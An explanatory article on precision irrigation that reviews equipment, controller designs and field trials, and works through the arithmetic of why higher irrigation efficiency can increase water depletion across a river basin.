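# When locally optimal automated control worsens system-level outcomes: evidence from precision irrigation

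## What is precision irrigation, and where does the water go?

Irrigation means watering crops by means other than rain. *Reuse of water in agricultural systems* (Droogers, Simons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that irrigation takes about 70% of the fresh water people withdraw from rivers, lakes and aquifers (the layers of sand and rock that wells tap). Irrigated land produces 48% of the value of all crops, although only 23% of cropland has irrigation equipment, according to *The State of the World's Land and Water Resources* (2025) from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

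Precision irrigation is the attempt to give each part of a field the water it needs, when it needs it, and little more. The term covers two things, and a farm can have either without the other. One is equipment that loses less water on the way to the plant. The other is the controller, software that decides when, where and how much to irrigate.

### The equipment

The simplest method is flood irrigation, also called gravity or surface irrigation, in which water runs across the field under its own weight, down furrows or into shallow basins. Pressurised systems push the water through pipes instead. They served 75% of irrigated acres in the western United States in 2023, up from 69% in 2013, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Pressurized irrigation systems dominate Western farmland, replacing gravity methods as efficiency increases*. Their share rose even though their acreage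 fell from 30 million to 29 million, because flood-irrigated acreage fell faster.

A centre pivot is a long pipe on wheeled towers that turns slowly about a fixed point and waters a circle. *Irrigation Systems and Land Treatment Practices* explains that the nozzles are larger towards the outer end, which travels faster, so that the rim gets as much water as the middle.

Farmers can mount the sprinklers on top of the pipe or hang them from it on hoses. Hanging sprinklers keep the water out of the wind and, if low enough, off the leaves. *In-Canopy vs. Above-Canopy Sprinklers* (Melvin and Martin, 2018) describes a midday test in hot, dry, windy weather at Bushland, Texas. Sprinklers on top of the pipe lost 15% of the water to evaporation and drift, spray heads hung from the pipe lost 8%, and a system that releases water close to the ground lost 2%. Most of the 15% evaporated from wet leaves,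 and only 3 percentage points were lost in the air. The true gap between the systems is somewhat smaller, because a crop draws less water through its roots while its leaves are wet.

Drip lines are tubes with small outlets that release water slowly beside the roots, on the surface or below it. In a hybrid called mobile drip, a pivot drags the tubes across the field. Utah State University Extension's *Guide to Irrigation Sprinkler Packages for Pivots and Laterals* lists approximate efficiencies of 78% for ordinary mid-height pivot sprinklers, 88% and 95% for two kinds of lower nozzle, and 97% for mobile drip. Efficiency here means the share of water leaving the nozzle or tube that reaches the root zone. In the university's 11 field trials, the advanced systems maintained yields with about 20% less water in some cases but not others.

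A variable-rate system applies different depths of water to different parts of one field. The cheaper version changes the speed of the pivot, so that each pie-shaped slice can get a different depth. The more expensive version adds valves that pulse sprinklers on and off, singly or in groups. USU Extension's *Precision Irrigation Guide for Center Pivots* puts the initial hardware cost for a typical 120-acre pivot at $1,800 for the cheaper version and $20,000 for the more expensive one.

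### The control loop

An automated controller works in a loop. A sensor measures soil moisture, a forecast supplies the expected rain, a program calculates how much more water the crop needs, and a valve or pump supplies it. Zangooei, Masoodpay and Ghaeini (2026), in *An Embedded Industrial Irrigation System with Weather-Integrated Intelligent Scheduling*, built a small controller at the University of Tehran and ran it for a month on one container of radishes. Four probes tracked soil moisture in four zones. When a zone's reading falls below a threshold, set at 40% in the trial, the program subtracts the rain in a two-day forecast from the zone's shortfall and runs the pump long enough to supply the rest.

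The trial used an earlier version of the program, which irrigated three times, for a planned total of 26.68 litres. One of those irrigations went ahead with 2.1 mm of rain in the two-day forecast. The program calculated the total, since the system did not measure flow, and the calculation does not cover where water goes after it drains past the roots.

Precision irrigation equipment is far more common on working farms than automation. USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Irrigation and Water Management* reports that sprinklers watered 30.8 million US acres in 2023, flood systems 18.3 million, and drip or similar low-flow systems 6.4 million. *Methods Used in Deciding When to Irrigate*, from the same survey, reports that 164,779 of 212,714 farms look at the condition of the crop, 27,831 use soil moisture sensors, 10,228 consider when their neighbours irrigate, and 1,627 use computer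 simulation models. Farmers could give more than one answer, and those who use sensors may still open the valves by hand. Evidence about irrigation and river basins therefore mostly concerns pipes, nozzles and the people who run them, and any conclusions about control software have to be inferred from it.

### Four destinations

A withdrawal is the water taken from a river or aquifer for irrigation. It equals the water applied to the field if none is lost on the way. Pérez-Blanco, Loch and Ward (2021) sort all withdrawn water into four destinations in *Agricultural water saving through technologies*.

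| Destination | What happens to the water | Example | Lost to the basin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive consumption | The crop turns it into vapour | Transpiration through the leaves | Yes |
| Unproductive consumption | It turns into vapour without helping the crop | Evaporation from wet soil; weeds | Yes |
| Recoverable return flow | It runs off or seeps into a river or aquifer that others can use | Seepage to a freshwater aquifer | No |
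| Unrecoverable return flow | It runs off or seeps to where nobody can use it | Drainage to the sea or a salty aquifer | Yes |

Productive consumption also goes by the plainer name of crop consumption. The basin is the river catchment or aquifer whose users share one supply, and depletion is the water lost to all further use within it. The definitions fit together as follows, provided that the amount stored in the soil and aquifer stays the same over the period:

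- withdrawal = crop consumption + other evaporation + recoverable return flow + unrecoverable return flow
- depletion = withdrawal − recoverable return flow
- irrigation efficiency = crop consumption of irrigation water ÷ withdrawal

Irrigation efficiency treats all water that crops do not consume alike. A litre that evaporates from bare soil lowers efficiency as much as a litre that seeps down to a neighbour's well, though only the evaporated litre depletes the basin. Pérez-Blanco and colleagues give worldwide efficiencies of 25% to 50%, but not all of the remainder is lost to the basin.

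Montana shows why it matters where the water goes. Irrigators there divert 10.5 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers one acre to a depth of one foot), and crops consume 2.6 million, according to a 2020 study by Lonsdale and Cross that Droogers and colleagues summarise. Although that is an efficiency of only about 25%, Lonsdale and Cross favoured keeping the state's canals unlined because the leaks refill the aquifers.

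### A loss to the field, a supply to the neighbour

The everyday sense of efficiency comes from engines and power stations, where waste heat disperses into the air and does no further work. In *Confronting the paradox of irrigation efficiency* (Atlas of Science), Grafton, Perry and Williams contrast this with irrigation, where runoff and seepage are losses to the farmer who paid for the water, but other people and ecosystems can often reuse them.

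A few rounds of reuse can consume most of a water supply. Droogers and colleagues consider a chain of farms, each of which consumes 40% of the water it receives and leaves the rest to drain to the next. If all the drainage is recoverable, then of every 100 units the first farm consumes 40, the second consumes 24 of the remaining 60, and the third consumes 14.4 of the remaining 36. Together the three farms consume 78% of the water, even though each is 40% efficient and would appear to waste more than half its supply if assessed alone.

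The size of a return flow thus depends on the evaluation boundary, meaning the area, period, people and quantities that a test counts. In another example from Droogers and colleagues, 100 units enter a canal that serves two irrigated blocks. The crops consume 50, 10 drain away beyond recovery, and 40 flow on downstream. Treating the blocks separately gives 20 units of recoverable return flow. Treating them as a single system gives 10, because the lower block has already reused 10 units from the upper one. Droogers and colleagues trace many false claims of water saving to confusion over this boundary.

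Return flows are also hard to account for because seepage may take weeks, months or even years to reappear in a river. The share returned varies by place as well. On the Colorado River in 2021, California's Palo Verde Irrigation District returned 545 million of the 1,000 million cubic metres it diverted, while the Imperial Irrigation District returned 239 million of 3,229 million, so no general figure fits both. In a literature search, Droogers and colleagues found only 45 studies that measured return flows under clear definitions. Return flows averaged 35% of the water supplied, and about half the studies reported between 30% and 50%. None of the studies established whether anyone downstream had used the recoverable part, which is what a basin manager most needs to know.

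Irrigation upgrades differ in which water losses they reduce. *Impact of Irrigation Technologies on Water Use* (Heeren, Wilkening and colleagues, 2023) compares two conversions in Nebraska, both of which raise irrigation efficiency. A furrow-irrigated field loses little water to evaporation and much more to runoff and seepage, so switching to buried drip lines mainly cuts return flow, and the field consumes about as much water as before. Moving a pivot's sprinklers from the top of the pipe down onto drop tubes cuts evaporation, especially in dry air, and the water saved stays in the basin.

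### The central finding

*The paradox of irrigation efficiency* (Grafton, Williams and colleagues, 2018) concluded that higher irrigation efficiency "rarely reduces water consumption". Governments subsidise drip lines and sprinklers partly because they expect the saved water to go to cities and the environment. Grafton and colleagues argue that the irrigator benefits but the public rarely gets the water, because officials have overlooked both the return flows that the old system supplied and the way farmers respond to the new one. They call for water accounts that cover the whole basin and an enforced cap on what irrigators may take. "Rarely" allows for exceptions, and Nebraska's dropped sprinklers suggest where to look for them. The cases that Grafton, Perry and Williams describe, in India, Idaho and Morocco, concern farmers who adopted more efficient irrigation, and none of them tests control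 software.

Three terms from economics and computer science help to examine whether software could produce the same result. An objective is the quantity that a designer builds a controller, or any other agent, to maximise or minimise. An irrigation controller might minimise the litres it pumps while keeping soil moisture above a set level. The buyer has a wider purpose, which seldom includes saving water for other people. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that farmers adopt efficient systems to raise profits, and found little evidence that conserving water was a factor.

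A proxy is a measurable quantity that somebody optimises in place of the outcome they want. Water applied to a field is often a proxy for water consumed, because a meter on the pump can record the amount applied. Specialists also confuse the two. A 2017 World Bank report cited an experiment by Ayars and colleagues as evidence that drip irrigation can raise yields "while reducing total water consumption". According to Pérez-Blanco and colleagues, Ayars objected that the research had reported reductions in water applied, not water consumed, and the Bank removed the phrase.

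An external effect is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision. After farmers in Morocco's Souss and Tensift basins took up subsidised drip irrigation, less water seeped down to aquifers that were already overused. That is a cost to everyone who pumps from those aquifers, including people who had no say in the switch to drip.

A controller meets its objective if it keeps the soil moist enough with as little water as possible. The water it no longer pumps may stay in the river for others, or it may be water that used to seep back to a neighbour's well. The controller's records look the same in either case. Can every field controller meet its objective while the basin as a whole gets worse?

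## What do automated irrigation controllers optimise?

Whether well-run controllers can harm a basin depends partly on the objectives that designers give them. Most of these objectives rest on the same piece of bookkeeping, a daily account of the water within reach of the crop's roots:

- soil water tomorrow = soil water today + rain + irrigation − evapotranspiration − drainage − runoff

Each term is a depth in millimetres, like rainfall, and one millimetre over a hectare is 10,000 litres. Soil water is the water stored in the root zone. In *Mímir*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume a root zone 600 mm deep, so soil that is 10% water by volume holds 60 mm. Evapotranspiration is water that leaves the field as vapour, from both leaves and wet soil. Drainage is water that sinks below the roots, and runoff is water that flows off the field over the surface.

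The water available to plants lies between the wilting point, at which they can draw no more from the soil, and field capacity, the most water the soil can hold against gravity. In Liu and colleagues' simplified model, any water above field capacity drains away.

Evapotranspiration covers crop consumption and other evaporation, while drainage and runoff make up the return flow. All these quantities include rain as well as irrigation. A program that tracks them can estimate how much water flows back out of the field, but not whether anyone can recover it.

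### Three ways to decide

The simplest controllers follow a threshold rule, like the one in the Tehran radish trial. A common version waits until the crop has used half the water available to it, then refills the soil towards field capacity. Designers can also blend several rules. *Development and field evaluation of a low-cost fuzzy logic irrigation controller* describes a vineyard device that combines soil moisture, air temperature and sunlight. It irrigated for 32 to 36 minutes when soil moisture was below 25%, the temperature was above 34 °C and the sun was strong, and it skipped irrigation after rain. The designer sets the objective of such a device implicitly by choosing these levels, and the device does not search for an optimum.

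Model predictive control replaces the fixed rule with a plan. The controller uses the water balance to simulate possible schedules for the days ahead and picks the one that scores best on its objective. It carries out only the first day of the plan, then takes new measurements and plans again the next day, so that forecast errors do not build up. *A semi-centralized multi-agent RL framework for efficient irrigation scheduling* (Agyeman et al., 2024) simulates a controller that plans 14 days ahead, applies the first day's amount and discards the other 13.

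The objective varies between designs. *Bilevel optimization for smart irrigation control* (2026) minimises the total water applied while keeping soil moisture at or above a minimum. Its soil moisture equations include runoff and deep seepage, but neither is part of the objective. A scheduler in *Graph-Based Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Benders Decomposition* (2025) aims to keep soil moisture within a zone that suits the crop.

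In reinforcement learning, the program learns a policy by trial and error, usually in a crop simulator because a real field has only one or two growing seasons a year. Before each decision, it receives the state, a list of quantities such as the date, soil moisture and plant size. It chooses an amount of water, then receives a score called the reward. Over many simulated seasons, training favours choices that lead to a higher total reward.

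### One day's decision

A typical reward has three parts:

- reward = crop value − water cost − stress penalty

The harvest may be months away, so the program incurs a stress penalty as soon as it lets the soil dry out. This penalty stands in for the yield that the farm would lose later.

Suppose a field holds 100 mm of water at field capacity and the crop suffers below 60 mm. Today the field holds 62 mm, no rain is due, and evapotranspiration will remove 6 mm. The prices in this example are invented. The day's growth is worth $25 a hectare, water costs $1 a millimetre, and the penalty is $3 for every millimetre below 60.

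| Irrigation | Soil water tomorrow | Drainage | Water cost | Stress penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 56 mm | 0 mm | $0 | $12 | $13 |
| 4 mm | 60 mm | 0 mm | $4 | $0 | $21 |
| 10 mm | 66 mm | 0 mm | $10 | $0 | $15 |
| 50 mm | 100 mm | 6 mm | $50 | $0 | −$25 |

The program would apply 4 mm. A small change to the reward can change the decision. With a labour charge of $10 for each irrigation, 4 mm would score $11, and waiting would score higher. In the last row, 6 mm drains away. The farm paid $6 for that water, and the reward is the same whether it refills a neighbour's well or ends up in a salty aquifer.

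Liu and colleagues describe one decision by their system, in which a language model proposes an amount of water and a simulation checks it. The soil held 19.7 mm of water, with a wilting point of 10.5 mm and a field capacity of 71.8 mm. Evapotranspiration was 3.8 mm and no rain was due. The language model proposed 8 mm and cut this to 4 mm after the first check. After the second, it reduced the amount to zero because the soil would stay above its lower limit for another day.

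The field would then hold 15.9 mm by the water balance, about 9% of the way from the wilting point to field capacity. A threshold rule that waits until half the available water is gone would have started irrigating at about 41 mm and could have applied up to 52 mm that day. The check's output listed drainage risk as one reason for cutting the proposal, but 8 mm would have left the soil far below field capacity, where the model's equation gives no drainage. Liu and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration, but it shows how much depends on how far ahead the simulation runs, which is 24 hours here.

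### Recent controllers and their rewards

Xu and He (2025), in *NDRL*, trained a reinforcement-learning program to water and fertilise cotton in a crop simulator, DSSAT. They had calibrated the simulator with two seasons of field data from a farm in Changji, Xinjiang. The program sets the amounts of water and fertiliser for 12 fixed dates. Its state includes the date, the leaf area and whether the crop is short of water or nitrogen. The reward is mainly the yield, with adjustments that favour larger doses when the crop is under stress and smaller ones when it is not. A heavy penalty applies if the season's irrigation reaches 537 mm, the amount the farm's comparison plot received.

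When it controlled both water and nitrogen, the program applied 501 mm of water in the simulated 2023 season and 488 mm in 2024, which was 7% and 9% less than the comparison plot received. Simulated yields were 9% and 7% higher than the plot's real yields. Some of that gain could be simulator error, which was 5.0% for 2023 yields and 2.7% for 2024. Xu and He also compared their program with a standard reinforcement-learning method. Their summary reports a 4.7% yield advantage in both years, but the yields they list give an advantage of 4.7% for 2023 and 1.4% for 2024. They measure water performance as yield per cubic metre of irrigation, which reflects water withdrawn rather than water consumed.

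In *Mímir*, a language model proposes an irrigation amount and can revise it up to three times. Ordinary code then compares amounts close to the proposal, as well as no irrigation and a full refill, and selects the one with the lowest predicted weighted sum of four quantities: water applied, the shortfall of soil water below a stress level, runoff, and drainage. A final step limits the amount to what the soil can hold.

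Liu and colleagues tested *Mímir* on past weather and soil records from potato fields in Michigan and maize fields in Texas and Colorado. Its average cost was 101, compared with 134 for the half-available-water rule and 791 for a replay of the irrigation the fields had actually received. It used about 51% less water than that replay. A reinforcement-learning program used even less water, about a seventh as much as *Mímir*, but had the highest cost, 924. Water use alone is a poor objective because a controller that never irrigated would score best.

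These scores are hard to interpret further. The paper does not give the weights in the cost function, so a reader cannot tell how much crop stress the system trades for a millimetre of water saved or a millimetre of drainage prevented. Nobody grew a crop on *Mímir*'s schedules, and the comparison includes no harvests. Liu and colleagues do not claim that a language model beats the best conventional optimiser.

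Systems that use language models can also optimise a much fuller measure of farm profit. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends a farmer weekly advice, while the farmer operates the valves. Language models set sensible limits on water and fertiliser, and an optimiser searches within those limits using the APSIM crop simulator. The reward is grain revenue minus the costs of fertiliser, water and labour, and minus penalties for waterlogging, excess nitrogen, drainage, nitrogen leaching and loss of soil carbon.

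Charan and colleagues simulated 11 maize seasons, from 2015 to 2025, in an irrigated and a rain-fed region of South Asia. They compared the system with the fixed irrigation and fertiliser calendar recommended for each region. In the irrigated region, the system raised mean yield by 15% and profit by 17%, and cut drainage by 53%. In 2023 it recommended a single irrigation of 63 mm, during a dry spell, where the calendar called for six irrigations. The environmental penalties averaged $267 a hectare, about 3% of revenue, so grain still dominates the objective.

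In one of their tests, an optimiser failed by its own standard. When they removed the limits that the language models set, the optimiser prescribed about 6,000 mm of water and 6 tonnes of nitrogen a hectare for the first week of the 2019 season. The predicted profit was about $6,421 a hectare, but under the real weather the simulated season ended in a loss of $2,887. Across all 11 seasons, mean profit fell by 76%, even though the reward still contained penalties for drainage and leaching. A farmer would notice that kind of failure in the accounts, but harm to the basin can happen while the farm's own results are excellent.

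Agents may need less training in future. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (2026), Kaushik, Tan and Yu had language-model agents manage a simulated crop without any training for the task. The agents used only a fraction of the water and fertiliser that reinforcement learning used. This comparison also measures inputs to the field.

### What the state and reward leave out

In these designs, the state describes the soil, crop and weather on one farm, with no variable for the neighbour's well. Two farms with the same readings would therefore get the same decision, even if one sat above a shared aquifer and the other beside the sea.

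Some designs include return flow in the objective, but they penalise it. In *Mímir* and *Agri-SCHOLAR*, every millimetre of drainage lowers the score. This suits the farmer and can protect groundwater from nitrate, but Charan and colleagues penalise drainage in addition to a separate penalty for nitrogen leaching. Over a usable aquifer, a controller that optimises this objective better will send less water down towards the neighbour's well. Whether the neighbour ends up with less water overall depends on what happens to the water the farm no longer pumps.

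The irrigated area is missing for the simpler reason that these programs treat the field as fixed. *Agri-SCHOLAR* calculates its reward per hectare. If a farmer used the saved water to irrigate a second field, the reward on the first would not change, and a controller on the second could earn an equally high reward. The farm's total water consumption would rise, but neither reward would reflect the increase.

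None of these systems plans far enough ahead to account for the water table over the next decade. *Mímir* looks one day ahead, the scheduler of Agyeman and colleagues looks 14 days ahead, and the cotton and maize systems plan to the end of a season. *Agri-SCHOLAR* penalises some lasting damage, such as the loss of soil carbon, but not a falling water table. It prices water per millimetre applied, so pumping that makes water scarcer or more expensive for everyone in later years does not affect this year's score.

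All four omissions are understandable. Farmers buy controllers for their own fields, and a soil probe cannot measure an aquifer several farms away. A designer could add a penalty for depletion, but would need data from outside the farm to calculate it.

### Results from real fields

Field trials avoid the errors of a simulator. One of the more informative trials took place in Puglia, in southern Italy, in 2023 and 2024, and researchers at the University of Bari Aldo Moro published it in *Plants, People, Planet*. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Precision farming cuts water use while raising crop yields, study finds* that the controller took readings every ten minutes. It opened the valve when soil-water potential, a measure of how tightly the soil holds its water, fell below −30 kilopascals, and closed it at −10. The comparison plots followed the local grower's usual practice.

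The controller used about 350 mm of irrigation on tomatoes in 2023, compared with 410 mm on the grower's plots, and about 400 mm compared with 470 mm in 2024, saving about 15% each year. Tomato yields averaged 138.6 tonnes per hectare under the controller, 35% more than the grower's 102.9. In table grapes, the controller used 14.5% less water in 2023 and 8.2% less in 2024. Grape yields did not differ to a statistically significant degree in 2023 and were higher under the controller in 2024.

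These savings are in water withdrawn, not water consumed by the crop, and other findings from the tomato plots suggest that consumption may not have fallen. During a drone flight in August 2024, 52% of the controlled canopy was below 29 °C, compared with 21% of the grower's. Evaporation cools leaves, so a cooler canopy generally means that the plants are transpiring more. The cooler canopy and much larger harvest make it likely that the controlled tomatoes consumed at least as much water as the others, although one flight is not enough to estimate a season's total.

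The controlled plots received 60 mm less irrigation than neighbouring plots and the same rain. If their evapotranspiration was no lower, their drainage and runoff together must have been at least 60 mm lower, unless their soil lost more of its stored water over the season. The grower would still have gained a great deal by producing more fruit with less pumping. But the basin would have gained only if the missing return flow had been going somewhere it could not be used.

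*Combined Effects of Deficit Irrigation and Biostimulation on Water Productivity* reports a different result from another trial in table grapes. Irrigation based on soil sensors used 30% less water than the farmer's practice, a saving of 1,336 cubic metres a hectare, and stem measurements showed that the vines were under more water stress than the farmer's. Drier vines tend to transpire less, so some of that saving was probably a real cut in consumption. The same type of sensor could therefore have opposite effects on the basin, depending on the moisture level the irrigator chooses to maintain.

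Reported savings also depend on the baseline. *Sustainable Water Management in an Evolving Tomato Cultivation Testbed* (Oddi, Belli and Davoli, 2026) reports that an automated system saved 0.13 cubic metres of water per square metre (130 mm) and raised water use efficiency by 22.2% compared with an earlier year of manual irrigation. Different weather in the two years could explain part of the improvement. The Puglia trial is stronger on this point because both treatments ran in the same seasons.

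### From the pump to the basin

The field results give good reason to think that a controller can maintain or raise yields with less pumping on one field over one season. Less pumping also lowers energy bills and often reduces nitrate in the groundwater. Extending the result to a basin requires knowing how much of the cut in withdrawal was also a cut in consumption.

Heeren and colleagues offer a way to estimate this. They plotted evapotranspiration against irrigation, using field data on maize under buried drip lines at North Platte, Nebraska. When a crop is short of water, nearly all of an extra millimetre of irrigation becomes vapour. That share falls as irrigation increases, and reaches zero once the crop has all the water it needs.

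In one example, a badly scheduled field receives 300 mm a season. Better scheduling technology cuts this to 250 mm, which is still more than the crop can use, so withdrawal falls by 50 mm but consumption does not fall. If a well-managed field goes from 250 mm to 200 mm, each millimetre cut from withdrawal reduces consumption by between 0 and 0.5 mm. For well-managed pivots that switch to variable-rate irrigation, data from two Nebraska sites give an average reduction of 0.43 mm per millimetre, so pumping 25 mm less reduces consumption by about 11 mm.

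Reported water savings can therefore be a misleading way to judge controllers. A large saving is easiest to report on a field where the farmer has been applying far too much water, but automating such a field may cut withdrawal without changing consumption.

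## How can more efficient irrigation deplete more water?

Part of the answer is arithmetic and holds however farmers behave. Let W be a farm's withdrawal and e its irrigation efficiency. The crop then consumes eW and leaves (1 − e)W unconsumed. Let r be the recoverable share of the unconsumed water. Depletion, D, is then:

- D = W − r(1 − e)W = W[1 − r(1 − e)]

A farm that withdraws 100 units of water, with e = 0.6 and r = 0.875, depletes 65 units. The crop consumes 60. Of the other 40, 35 return to the basin and 5 evaporate or drain away for good.

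Suppose the farm raises its efficiency to 0.9. In *Myths and Maths of Water Efficiency*, Gómez Gómez and Pérez Blanco (2013) give 0.9 as typical of drip irrigation, compared with 0.5 for gravity systems and 0.7 for sprinklers. The effect on the basin depends on how much water the farm then withdraws.

| Case | Withdrawal | Crop consumption | Recoverable return flow | Depletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
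| Before the upgrade (e = 0.6) | 100 | 60 | 35 | 65 |
| After: same crop consumption | 66.7 | 60 | 5.8 | 60.8 |
| After: same depletion | 71.2 | 64.1 | 6.2 | 65 |
| After: withdrawal cut by a fifth | 80 | 72 | 7 | 73 |
| After: same withdrawal | 100 | 90 | 8.75 | 91.25 |

If the crop still consumes 60 units, the farm withdraws 33.3 fewer units, but depletion falls by only 4.2 because most of the water it no longer withdraws used to return. If the farm continues to withdraw 100 units, depletion rises to 91.25, 40% more than before.

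A small increase in crop growth is enough to cancel the basin's gain. If crop consumption rises by 7%, from 60 to 64.1, depletion returns to 65, even though the farm withdraws 29% less water than before. The formula is the same whether a nozzle or a program raised the efficiency. A controller that cut withdrawal to 80 at an efficiency of 0.9 would fully meet its objective by reducing pumping by 20% and keeping the soil moist, but it would also increase depletion by 12%.

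The basin total also does not show who gains and who loses. Suppose the farm pumps from a river and its seepage feeds the neighbours' wells. If crop consumption stays at 60, the river keeps 33.3 more units and the wells receive 29.2 fewer. Where people already use all the water in a basin, any extra depletion by one farm must come from another supply. "Higher consumption comes from someplace -- someone else's use," the water economist Frank Ward told Boxall (2008) in *Farming with drip irrigation consumes more water*.

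An aquifer's level holds steady when pumping minus the water that seeps back equals natural recharge. If natural recharge is 65 units, the aquifer can support a withdrawal of 100 at the old efficiency but only 71.2 at the new one. *The Pitfalls of Efficiency in Irrigation Modernization*, a preliminary paper by Cunha-e-Sá and Roseta-Palma (2019), applies this balance to a model of many identical farms above one aquifer. In the model, higher efficiency leaves less water in the aquifer once its level settles, even though each farm ends up pumping less. This result holds when a planner manages the aquifer for the farms' joint long-run profit. Farms that each ignore their effect on the others would draw the aquifer down further.

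The formula keeps r fixed, so it assumes that an upgrade cuts permanent losses and return flow in the same proportion. Real upgrades seldom do, as the two Nebraska conversions showed. If new equipment on the example farm stopped only the 5 units of permanent loss, withdrawal would fall to 95 and depletion to 60, but efficiency would rise only to 0.63. The basin would save 5 units, more than it would save if efficiency rose to 0.9 with crop consumption unchanged. Ranking projects by the efficiency they reach could therefore favor those that save less water.

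### The price of a unit consumed

How much water a farm withdraws after an upgrade depends on what it pays. Farmers and households generally pay for the water they take, not the part they consume. The New Republic's *Are We Wasting Less Water Than We Think?* points out that a Las Vegas resident pays the same for a gallon used in the shower, which flows back to the Colorado River, as for a gallon used on the lawn, most of which probably does not.

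A farm that pays a price p for each unit of water it withdraws pays p/e for each unit its crops consume, because it has to withdraw 1/e units to supply it. At a constant water price of $1, raising efficiency from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the cost of a unit consumed by a third, from $1.67 to $1.11.

The farm's response depends on its price elasticity of demand, E. This is the percentage by which crop consumption rises when its unit cost falls by 1%. Three results follow for a 1% gain in efficiency:

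- The unit cost falls by about 1%, so crop consumption rises by E%. It rises whenever E is above 0.
- Withdrawal is crop consumption divided by e, so it changes by (E − 1)%. It rises only if E is above 1.
- Depletion is crop consumption multiplied by [r + (1 − r)/e], which is the depletion that goes with each unit the crop consumes. A 1% gain in efficiency lowers that multiplier by (1 − r)/(1 − r + re)%.

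Depletion therefore rises if the growth in crop consumption outweighs the fall in the multiplier:

- E > (1 − r)/(1 − r + re)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.125/0.65, or about 0.19. The elasticity can exceed that even when demand is quite unresponsive to price. The threshold falls as efficiency rises, so the break-even elasticity for the whole step from 0.6 to 0.9 is about 0.16. The next table holds elasticity constant over that step.

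| Elasticity (E) | Crop consumption | Withdrawal | Depletion (65 before the upgrade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 62.5 | 69.4 | 63.4 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 81.6 | 74.5 |
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 91.25 |
| 1.2 | 97.6 | 108.4 | 99.0 |

Between 0.16 and 1, the farm withdraws less water but the basin loses more. Anyone who judged the upgrade by the pump meter, which measures only withdrawals, would count it as a success.

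The width of that range depends on r. At r = 0, no unconsumed water is recoverable, as on a farm that drains into the sea. Depletion then equals withdrawal, so the pump meter measures it accurately, and the threshold is 1. At r = 1, others can reuse all the water the crop does not consume. Depletion then equals crop consumption, the threshold is 0, and any positive response to the lower cost increases depletion. At r = 0.5 and the same starting efficiency, the threshold is 0.63.

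Economists call the extra use of a resource that results from using it more efficiently the rebound effect, and they usually express it as a share of the expected saving. A rebound above 100% outweighs the saving and is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865. With irrigation, the size of the rebound depends on whether it is measured by withdrawal or depletion, so two analysts could correctly report different rebounds for the same farm. In the case where the upgraded farm withdraws 71.2 units, the rebound in withdrawal is 14%, because the farm uses 4.6 of the 33.3 units it was expected to save, while the rebound in depletion is 100%.

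### The cost of running the equipment

So far the only cost has been the price of water. Gómez Gómez and Pérez Blanco also include the energy and labour needed to apply it, which usually cost more for drip than for gravity irrigation. If applying a unit costs c, a unit of crop consumption costs (p + c)/e. Suppose water costs $4 a unit and application costs $2, so a unit consumed costs $10 at an efficiency of 0.6. If drip raises the application cost to $5 and the efficiency to 0.9, a unit consumed still costs $10. The farm then has no price incentive to consume more, and the basin keeps its 4.2 units.

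Gómez Gómez and Pérez Blanco combine these effects into one expression for withdrawal. In the notation used above, with s for application's share of the total cost per unit withdrawn, and g for the percentage rise in application cost that comes with a 1% gain in efficiency:

- percentage change in withdrawal = −1 + E − (E × s × g)

The −1 is the engineer's saving, the amount by which withdrawal would fall if crops consumed no more than before. Gómez Gómez and Pérez Blanco note that many forecasts include only that term. They cite Spain's national irrigation plan, which budgeted €3,056 million to modernise 1.135 million hectares between 2000 and 2008. The other two terms are how farmers respond when water becomes more productive and how much higher running costs restrain their water use.

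Subsidised energy weakens that restraint. Gómez Gómez and Pérez Blanco think withdrawal itself could rise in a dry region with cheap water, subsidised power and unused irrigation capacity. Better equipment would then save the least water in the places that most need to save it. They offer no measured elasticities, so the paper shows when a paradox is possible but not how often it happens.

Cunha-e-Sá and Roseta-Palma raise a related concern about solar pumps, which cost almost nothing to run once installed. Scheduling software may resemble a solar pump more than a drip line, because it adds little to the cost of applying each litre and may save labour. If so, running costs would limit consumption less after a farm automates than after it lays drip lines, though no study cited here tests that inference.

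### What the formulas simplify

The derivation assumes that a farm can buy any amount of water at one price. Many farms instead receive a fixed allocation. If a farm always uses all of it, withdrawal stays the same whatever the efficiency, so the result for the basin is the same as with an elasticity of 1, and depletion in the example rises to 91.25. Other farms pay a flat fee by area, so an extra unit of water costs them nothing before or after the upgrade. The price mechanism therefore does not apply to them, and supply, land and the needs of the crop limit their use.

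A constant elasticity is also only an approximation. A field that already receives all the water it can use will not consume more when water becomes cheaper, so further growth in consumption has to come from other crops or other fields. If many farms upgrade and bring larger harvests to the same market, crop prices may also fall and reduce the incentive to expand.

The water balance leaves out the delay in return flow and the water's quality. It counts each unit of return flow as either fully recoverable or fully lost, although water that has passed through a fertilised field is worth less than water that never left the river.

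### Where the extra consumption comes from

An elasticity combines several physical changes on the farm into one number. The least visible of them is fuller watering. Farmers who irrigate by flooding often give their crops less water than they need, especially in dry years, because a smaller harvest costs less than the water needed for a full one. *Basin impacts of irrigation water conservation policy* (Brinegar and Ward, 2009) describes this practice, known as deficit irrigation, as common in southern New Mexico. Drip lines deliver more of each litre to the roots, so the plants transpire more and grow more. For many crops, yield rises roughly linearly with evapotranspiration, so a larger harvest usually means that more water leaves the field as vapour.

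Fuller watering can happen without the farmer planning to expand. The farmer pumps less, sees a better crop, and has no instrument that shows how much the leaves are transpiring. Controllers can increase transpiration as readily as drip lines can, because a program that keeps soil moisture above a set level removes the dry spells that used to limit it. The cool canopy and heavy crop of the automated tomatoes in Puglia are consistent with this. Brinegar and Ward interviewed panels of growers who had changed from flood to drip, and found that most had switched to raise yields and cut costs other than water.

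Farmers can also change what they grow. *Water use efficiency across scales* describes dryland countries that heavily subsidised new irrigation systems, after which farmers partly or wholly replaced cereals and legumes with more profitable crops. Income per hectare rose, but farms became more specialised and some became too dependent on water. More profitable crops don't necessarily need more water, but perennials such as orchard trees need it every year, which makes it harder to cut back in a drought.

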